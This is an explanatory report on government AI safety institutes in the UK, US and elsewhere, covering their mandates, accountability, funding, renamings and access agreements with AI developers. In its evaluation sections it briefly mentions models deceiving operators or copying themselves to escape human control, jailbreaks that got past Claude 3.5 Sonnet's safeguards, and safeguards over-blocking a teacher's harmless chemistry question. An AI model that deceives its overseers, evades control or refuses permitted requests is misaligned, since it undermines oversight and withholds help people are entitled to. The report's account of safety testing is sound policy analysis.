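# Government AI safety institutes: mandates, accountability, and whether they restrict the uses of AI

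## What is a government AI safety institute?

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced AI models and advise on the risks those models pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan set up a third in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest compared the three in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) and found that all of them were part of government, dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They were small organisations. In 2024 the US institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million, while the UK institute had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the US institute became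 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

Some critics object that AI safety institutes let unelected experts make decisions that belong to the public. Others fear that the institutes could restrict what people may use AI for. The strength of either criticism depends on what an institute can do, and public debate often fails to distinguish between several different activities.

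### Frontier models and the case for public testers

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a tenant's letter, explaining a chemistry paper and searching a program for security flaws. The declaration signed at Bletchley, which Araujo and colleagues reproduce, defines frontier models by comparison, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", rather than by a fixed score. The frontier therefore moves, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. The declaration also covers specialised systems with dangerous abilities, and its signatories expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

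Developers train AI models on very large quantities of data instead of programming each ability, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do, and they may miss something. In 2023 the companies did most of this testing themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave several reasons for not leaving it to them. Developers had no common testing standard, and nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify their results. Outside testers would be free of commercial pressure. Some tests also require secret knowledge, such as how to build a weapon, to judge whether a model would help someone do it. Ministers also needed to understand the technology to write sensible rules for it. Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, made this last point when he said that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance",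 in a speech quoted in Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*

This was a government's case for a body it had created itself. The argument from secrecy works well for nuclear or biological weapons, but less well for computer attacks, where private firms hold much of the expertise. A few non-profit organisations had also begun independent testing in late 2022 and early 2023, although Araujo and colleagues doubt that they could have kept up with the industry alone.

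### Evaluations, safeguards and access agreements

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Testers set the model tasks, record what it does and score the results. To measure hacking ability, for example, they might give it a practice computer network and count how many steps of an intrusion it completes. The UK government planned evaluations in four areas:

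- abilities that would help criminals and other attackers;
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of safeguards;
- abilities that might let a model slip out of human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

An evaluation that takes place before the developer releases the model goes by the name of pre-deployment testing.

Evaluations are better at showing that a model can do a task than that it can't. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly or missed a technique that a determined user would find. The UK government acknowledged from the start that evaluations might not reveal everything a model can do, and it said that AISI would not declare any system "safe".

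Developers use safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They train the model to refuse such requests, add filters (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and monitor use for suspicious patterns. People try to get round all of these with "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. In November 2024, the UK and US institutes jointly used jailbreaks to test an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Digital Watch, the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which specialists call over-blocking. For example, a model may refuse to tell a chemistry teacher which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, because a poisoner could ask the same question.

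Most frontier models run on their developers' own computers, so an outsider sees only what any customer sees. Under an access agreement, a developer lets an institute test its models more closely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, says companies enter these agreements with CAISI "on a voluntary basis". NIST (2026) reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testing without safeguards helps show what somebody could extract after breaking them, since a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it.

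An institute can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then download and run the model. CAISI has evaluated Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose evaluation NIST dates to April 2026. For closed models, institutes depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes' government status gave them more leverage, because a company that refused a voluntary request risked tougher rules later.

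### Testing, advising, setting standards, regulating and licensing

Suppose a new model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. An institute can establish this by testing the model. It can then advise someone with the power to act, such as a minister, another agency or the developer, but any of them may decide to do nothing.

Setting standards means writing down general methods, such as how to test a model for hacking ability or what protections a developer should have in place before releasing a model that passes the test. Companies may ignore a standard unless a law or contract obliges them to follow it. Regulating creates legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. Licensing is the strictest form of regulation because the developer may not release the model until an official has approved it.

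Governments asked the first institutes to test AI, give advice and do some work on standards. The UK government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, similarly said of models in May 2025 that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But he also wanted a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?", and the British government had declined to offer that verdict. An official statement that a model is safe or unsafe could influence buyers and insurers even if it were not legally binding.

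The EU AI Office is the main exception because it enforces the European Union's AI Act. The Schwartz Reisman Institute explains in *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?* that the office can demand documents from developers and even withdraw a model from the market. Its work also shows how a standard can acquire legal weight. Araujo and colleagues contrast the light-touch drafting of standards in Japan and the United States with the European practice, in which standards feed into a wider regulatory process. A technical document that serves as guidance in one country may therefore be part of a legal obligation in another.

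### A unit in a ministry and a statutory body

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Michelle Donelan, the minister in charge in 2023, presented the plan for AISI to Parliament as a policy paper, which states what the government intends and has no legal force of its own. Ministers can rename a unit created this way, change its work or close it without a vote in Parliament.

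The American institute began in a similar position, inside NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, Digital Watch warned that the institute was vulnerable to changes in political priorities because it operated under a presidential order. Such a change came in June 2025, when Lutnick announced in a US Department of Commerce statement (2025) that the institute would become CAISI "under the direction of President Trump". The conversion required no act of Congress.

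An act of the legislature creates a statutory body and sets its duties and powers. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is a statutory body, so a minister who wanted to abolish it would have to persuade Parliament to change the law. An act can also give a body powers that a ministerial unit lacks, such as the right to demand information from companies. A body can have such powers without existing independently. The EU AI Office, for example, is a department of the European Commission, but its powers come from legislation.

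In both arrangements, elected office-holders delegate a task to officials who remain answerable to them, but the officials answer in different ways. The head of a ministerial unit reports to a minister, who answers to the legislature for what the unit does. A statutory body is more independent of the minister of the day, and its founding act usually gives it its own duties to the legislature.

### Judging a model and judging a use

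Judging a model means asking what it can do and how well its safeguards hold, whoever is using it, while judging a use means asking whether a particular person or organisation may apply AI to a particular purpose. For example, when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, its customers will want to know whether the model discriminates and whether they can appeal, and testing the model's hacking ability would not answer either question.

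Existing regulators and courts handle most questions about how AI is used. Australia has made this division of labour fairly explicit. Its AI Safety Institute gives regulators technical support and analyses and tests models and applications, while largely technology-neutral laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination govern how people use them. Ilott, the AISI director, took much the same view of Britain. In a speech reported by Digital Watch, Ilott argued that no single institution could deal with every risk from AI, because building one "would be like duplicating government itself".

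Evaluating a model sometimes overlaps with judging its uses. The AI Security Institute notes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, in which a model is only one component, under conditions that resemble real use. Such a test comes closer to judging a use. Evaluations can also affect which uses are permitted, meaning those that the law, the developer's terms and the model's safeguards all allow. A developer that tightens a filter after an evaluation may rule out some requests that no law forbids.

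### The main bodies

Published comparisons differ by a few months on when some of these bodies began, probably because some count from the announcement and others from the start of work. Araujo and colleagues date the US institute to November 2023, while the Centre for Future Generations, in *The AI Safety Institute Network*, gives 2 February 2024. Singapore gave the role to an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Australian ministers announced an institute later, in November 2025, and, MLex (2025) reported, expected it to start work in early 2026.

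The US body has the newest name. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition for now, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI is therefore listed on its official page as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although some of its assessments there still use the older abbreviation. Canada's institute also shortens its name to CAISI.

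| Jurisdiction | Founded | Host | Legal basis at founding | Present name | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministers' decision | AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Presidential order | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI | Digital Watch; NIST |
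| European Union | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | EU AI Office | Digital Watch |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Government decision | AI Safety Institute | Araujo and colleagues |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation of an existing centre | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Carnegie Endowment; AI Security Institute |
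| South Korea | May 2024 (announced) | – | – | AI Safety Institute | Digital Watch |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Digital Watch; AI Security Institute |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Ministers' decision | AI Safety Institute | Australia's AI Safety Institute; MLex |

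These eight jurisdictions, along with France and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The Government of Canada published their joint mission statement for the launch as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

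## What was the UK institute set up to do?

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. The taskforce's first job was to accelerate Britain's capability in foundation models, general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair and reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. They promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

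By September 2023, when the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce, its emphasis had moved towards the dangers of AI. Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, announced an advisory board of specialists in AI research and national security. The taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for dangerous abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". In a second progress report, Hogarth wrote that the research team had tripled and that the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models.

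The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the time of the Bletchley summit that November. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. AISI took over the taskforce's testing and research. The taskforce's duties to promote AI, by finding new uses for it in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, went to policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also housed AISI.

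### The founding paper

In the founding policy paper, CP 960, ministers gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission involves finding things out and warning people, but includes no duty to stop companies from doing anything. The government did hope that the institute's work would inform later regulation and, by making AI safer, encourage people to adopt it.

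The founding paper describes £100 million as the initial investment in the taskforce. Ministers also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The funding was therefore more generous than Araujo, Fort and Guest suggest when they describe £100 million that had to last until 2030.

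The first of the three core functions the paper gave the institute was evaluations. These were planned in four areas: attackers, weak safeguards, loss of human control, and the effect of AI on society. Ministers defined the last area broadly, to include psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. They expected some of this work to be done after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. Laboratory tests that detect biased answers can't measure how many people a biased system has turned down for a job.

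The institute was also meant to do research, because ministers accepted that testing alone would not make AI safe. They suggested it could build tools for governing AI, such as techniques for finding bias in training data or checking whether developers were complying with regulations. They also wanted it to develop better evaluations, and new ways to make AI systems safer where companies and universities were neglecting the problem.

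The remaining function was the voluntary exchange of information. Competition law and trade secrets can stop companies from telling one another about dangers they have found, so ministers thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between. They also proposed a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems, and planned to share test results with other countries where it was safe. The institute would provide the secretariat for an international scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

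### The limits on its role

The institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", and it is not responsible for release decisions. The goal of its evaluations "will not be to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and the UK government defined them as something other than pass/fail tests.

Under these limits, AISI cannot certify that a model is safe and has no power of veto, but it can still have considerable influence by reporting that a model is dangerous. Ministers also wanted companies to respond to its findings, "taking action where governments identify potential risks", though a developer that ignored a warning would break no law. The paper therefore gives AISI no authority over how people use AI, even though the institute's findings were expected to change what companies do.

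### The change of name in 2025

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

In the letter, Kyle (2025) said AISI would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He still included possible harm "from the models themselves", with no criminal involved. AISI gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and was told to test models from any country, with or without published weights. It would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

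Kyle gave several reasons for the change. The new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and AI's abilities in areas relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. Other parts of the department were already dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also argued that Britain had to control AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

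In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) went further, writing that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak had also said that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Kyle's account could still be true of how the staff had spent their time.

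Freedom of speech, by contrast, was not among the evaluation priorities of 2023. The closest priorities were large-scale disinformation and effects on democracy, so Kyle was mostly ruling out work that AISI had never been given. That should reassure people who fear that a government laboratory might start judging opinions, but the assurance is a minister's policy, and a later minister could easily withdraw it.

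The word "security" is a poor guide to the institute's work. In the founding paper, "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack or theft, whereas Kyle meant protecting the country from what people might do with AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) drew the usual distinction, in which safety concerns harm in general and security implies an adversary. The group feared a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Under the paper's distinction, a model that escapes human control because of a fault in its training is a safety problem, yet AISI still studies this problem.

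### Objections to the new remit

The complaint that AISI had become too narrow came mainly from British organisations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that a "whole range of harms to people and society" might go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and doubted whether the government still had a plan for such cases. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, feared that ministers would leave decisions about training data to the largest internet platforms.

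The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that AISI might examine the use of AI in defence, but warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve military systems before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships". A broader remit would not have answered this objection, which was about how thorough and independent the testing would be.

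Other critics thought AISI already paid too much attention to risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect good practice in using AI.

In SC UK's *More Than a Name*, a government spokesperson said that the mandate was "now crystal clear" and that AISI would concentrate on the most serious risks, as the public expected. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". Neither reply addressed Khlaaf's point about industry, and in the written statement Kyle described AISI's work as rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies. The government gave Birtwistle a better answer, that other officials in the department were working on bias. That answer has been weaker since July 2026, when the government broke up the department and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery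 of Government changes* (2026) did not specify who would take over that work. Discrimination law still applies to companies and public bodies that use AI, but it doesn't replace research into how the systems go wrong.

### AISI at the end of 2026

In the July 2026 reorganisation, Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved responsibility for AISI from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it had been since 2023, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's website still places it in the old department. The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of getting the civil service to use AI, so AISI still shares a department with officials whose job is to promote the technology, and it is now closer to the Prime Minister.

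The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director earlier in 2026. Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

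The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year. It also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, and employs more than 100 technical staff as well as policy and operations teams. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives that figure as a total, not an annual increase.

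AISI also funds research elsewhere, with more than £15 million in grants. A ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a larger figure of up to £27 million, but that figure is for the Alignment Project, a consortium of funders that AISI supports. The project's grants go to research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) divides its technical research into monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing solutions such as safeguards. Its publications include the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it has released many of its testing tools as open source. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and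 note that non-profits around the world have adopted its testing software.

The directors' letter to Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, had the most visible political effect. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed that AI, on its current course, "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but were "highly uncertain". They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

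Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He called for international agreement on keeping humans in control of AI and announced a cabinet committee on the technology. The advice had plainly reached the person with the power to act on it, but it was not the only influence, since he also mentioned conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

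### How the work has changed since 2023

The institute's evaluation work has grown most clearly. AISI had just over 30 researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and its technical staff has roughly tripled since then. Its research has also grown, from the founding paper's general reference to "novel approaches to safer AI systems" to separate lines of work on whether models behave as intended and how to control those that don't.

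The AI Security Institute now does less work on social harm. Bias is no longer a focus, but the institute still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society could cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. Its information sharing has also shifted towards governments and companies. It now describes its purpose as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and its summary of its work does not include the public reporting process that ministers proposed in 2023.

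Setting standards was a minor theme in the founding paper but has become a prominent task for AISI. In October 2026 the AI minister gave AISI a "significant role" in shaping technical standards, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The following month the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami. Those standards would bind companies only if a legislature wrote them into law.

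None of AISI's functions has legal force so far. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Its access to models before release depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has been under threat. Burnham asked developers to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but did not order them to accept it. The Prime Minister's Office promised to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but described it as a law for essential services, data centres and IT providers, and mentioned no new powers for AISI.

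## What was the US institute set up to do, and how has its job changed?

The US institute's job came from two documents published in the same week of 2023: an executive order from President Joe Biden and an announcement by the Department of Commerce. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use the powers they already have, and a later president can revoke it.

### What Biden asked of NIST

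Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its subjects ranged from weapons and cyber-attacks to discrimination, jobs and privacy. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, had 270 days to:

- write guidelines for developing AI safely, including an addition to NIST's existing risk framework to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content;
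- begin work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws;
- help provide environments in which to test AI.

NIST was told to work out how testing should be done, but not to test companies' models itself. Biden expected developers to do the red-teaming themselves, and he told the Department of Energy to build tools to check models for nuclear, biological and chemical dangers.

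In the same order, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require some developers to report to the government under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. This applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control. Until officials settled on a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in red-teaming, but they did not need approval to release it.

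### Did the order create the institute?

Biden's 2023 executive order does not mention an AI safety institute, although several accounts trace the institute to it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says a 2023 executive order established the institute, and Digital Watch described it as operating under a presidential order. Biden did use the order to set up other bodies by name, establishing a White House AI Council and telling the Secretary of Homeland Security to form an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board.

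The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that its agency NIST would set up the institute to support the work Biden's executive order had just given the department. The institute was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could study new risks. It was also to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". That role went further than the order's instructions to NIST, and it is the part of the job the institute became best known for.

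Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, called the institute "not a direct output" of the order and attributed it to the Commerce Department's longstanding authorities. NIST described the connection more loosely. Its *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, said the agency had established the institute "at the direction of President Biden", and three months later NIST said only that the institute had followed the order. These accounts are compatible if Biden wanted an institute and the department used its existing powers to create one. Critics who blame the order are therefore wrong about the legal mechanism, though Congress never voted on the institute, as they point out.

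### The first goals and the 2024 agreements

Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, published the institute's strategy in May 2024. It rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute would advance the science, spread good practice, and support other organisations working on AI safety. Her department thought the science was badly underdeveloped, with no standard measurements for frontier models and immature methods of testing them. Outside organisations took part through a consortium of about 280 members, which the department listed among its achievements under the order.

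The institute still needed access to the models, and on 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to get it. NIST described the agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and would work with it on research into how to measure and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

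Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute's access to models therefore depended on the companies' consent, whereas the reports required under Biden's order rested on a presidential instruction, a difference that became important five months later.

### What survived when Trump rescinded the order

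The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order on the ground that it stifled innovation, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended Biden's instructions to NIST and his instruction to require reports from developers, but it did not close the institute or end the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

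The institute was still at risk. In a second order, published by the Federal Register (2025) at the end of January, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, where the law allowed. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the institute's future had still not been addressed. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected its staff to keep working until Trump told the Commerce Department otherwise.

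In February, after press reports of planned job cuts at NIST, Meyer (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for" in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. That proved wrong, but the staff had to wait for the administration to decide what it wanted from them.

### The renaming of June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. His complaint poorly describes the institute, which had no regulatory powers. It fits Biden's compulsory reporting rules better, but Trump had already revoked the order they were based on.

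Lutnick's list of tasks is more informative than his criticism. The table compares that list with what officials said about the institute in 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | The institute under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside partners | Industry, universities, civil society and other governments | Industry, as its "primary point of contact" in government |
| Tests of American models | Capabilities and safety risks across a range of areas | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
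| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rival countries' systems, their adoption, and possible backdoors or malign influence |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing and authentication of AI-generated content | Voluntary standards, mainly for security |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with allied institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure US dominance of international standards |

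Opinions differed on how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Carson's group had reason to stress continuity because it wanted the body to survive, but CAISI's daily work supports much of his view. CAISI remained inside NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements, and still tested for the cyber and biological dangers that Biden had singled out in 2023.

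A project with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, also continued. The company and the institute announced it in February 2025, before the renaming, and published its first result in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The set was designed partly to measure how much a model helps a novice. The government chose chemistry. Developing benchmarks for dangerous abilities was one of the jobs Biden had given NIST three years earlier.

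Carvao's reading is stronger on the institute's purpose. Lutnick did not mention universities or civil society, which had been among its founding partners, and the standards for authenticating AI-generated content disappeared from the list. The largest change was a new task, opposing foreign regulation. A measurement laboratory gains influence abroad when other governments trust its results. CAISI now has to measure American and rival models while also defending American companies' interests, so a foreign regulator has some reason to check its findings against someone else's. The findings may still be right, and other scientists can repeat CAISI's tests on any model whose weights are public.

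### The AI Action Plan and what it would cost

The White House published the action plan that Trump had ordered in July 2025, and gave CAISI much more to do. The Institute for Progress, a think tank known as IFP, combined the plan's tasks with Lutnick's list, sorted them into four groups and estimated the annual cost of doing each one fully:

- **Bringing expertise into government ($3.5 million).** CAISI would hire leading researchers, run hackathons and work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on problems such as understanding how models work internally.
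- **Developing evaluations and standards ($24.6 million).** This covers tests for weapons-related abilities, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, as well as standards for secure government data centres and for responding to incidents.
- **Monitoring AI and running the tests ($13.7 million).** CAISI would repeatedly assess American and foreign models, study how other countries use AI, and help set up a centre through which banks, utilities and similar firms could warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.
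- **Sharing results and shaping standards ($10.2 million).** Staff would brief other agencies, work with companies and represent the United States in international standards bodies.

These come to $52 million. Managers, support staff, contractors, computing and other overheads raise the total to as much as $84 million a year. IFP thinks CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards for $26 million, but could not do many of the secondary tasks.

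CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 budget year. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest came from a government technology loan spread over two years. Trump requested $27 million for 2027, which would pay for roughly the limited version. The administration prepared that request before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a sharp improvement in carrying out cyber-attacks without human help.

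IFP was arguing for a larger budget, and its method is rough because it applied one salary to every employee. IFP says this overstates the cost of administrative staff and understates that of senior researchers. The total is still plausible because it is close to what Britain spends on AISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, put the American body's annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget.

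As IFP notes, the action plan recommends what agencies "should" do but does not legally bind them. CAISI could neglect half of its tasks for lack of money without breaking the law, and the administration could still cite the plan as evidence that someone is responsible for them.

### The agreements of May 2026

The government was unprepared for Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic at first let only selected companies use it because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. IFP describes a hurried response in which the White House assembled a task force from several agencies, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks after the release, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyber-attack still had no access to the model.

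On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluating models before and after release and for joint research. CAISI reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Specialists from across the government can take part in the tests and give advice through the TRAINS Taskforce.

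CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the action plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda. NIST's 2026 announcement does not list the terms that changed, but it focuses on national security and "the state of international AI competition", whereas the 2024 announcement focused on safety research and feedback to developers. It also does not mention the British institute, which was a collaborator in 2024. NIST still expected the tests to lead to voluntary improvements in the companies' products.

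The new agreements brought more companies into an arrangement that the Biden administration had begun. Axios called them "a sharp change" from an approach that had put rapid innovation first. That fairly describes the White House, where officials were by then considering official clearance for new models. CAISI itself changed less, because it had been testing models throughout. In June, Trump followed the agreements with Executive Order 14409, on testing before release.

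### Rewriting the job without a vote

The administration dropped "safety" from the institute's name in 2025 but extended the institute's testing of unreleased models a year later, without a vote in Congress on either change.

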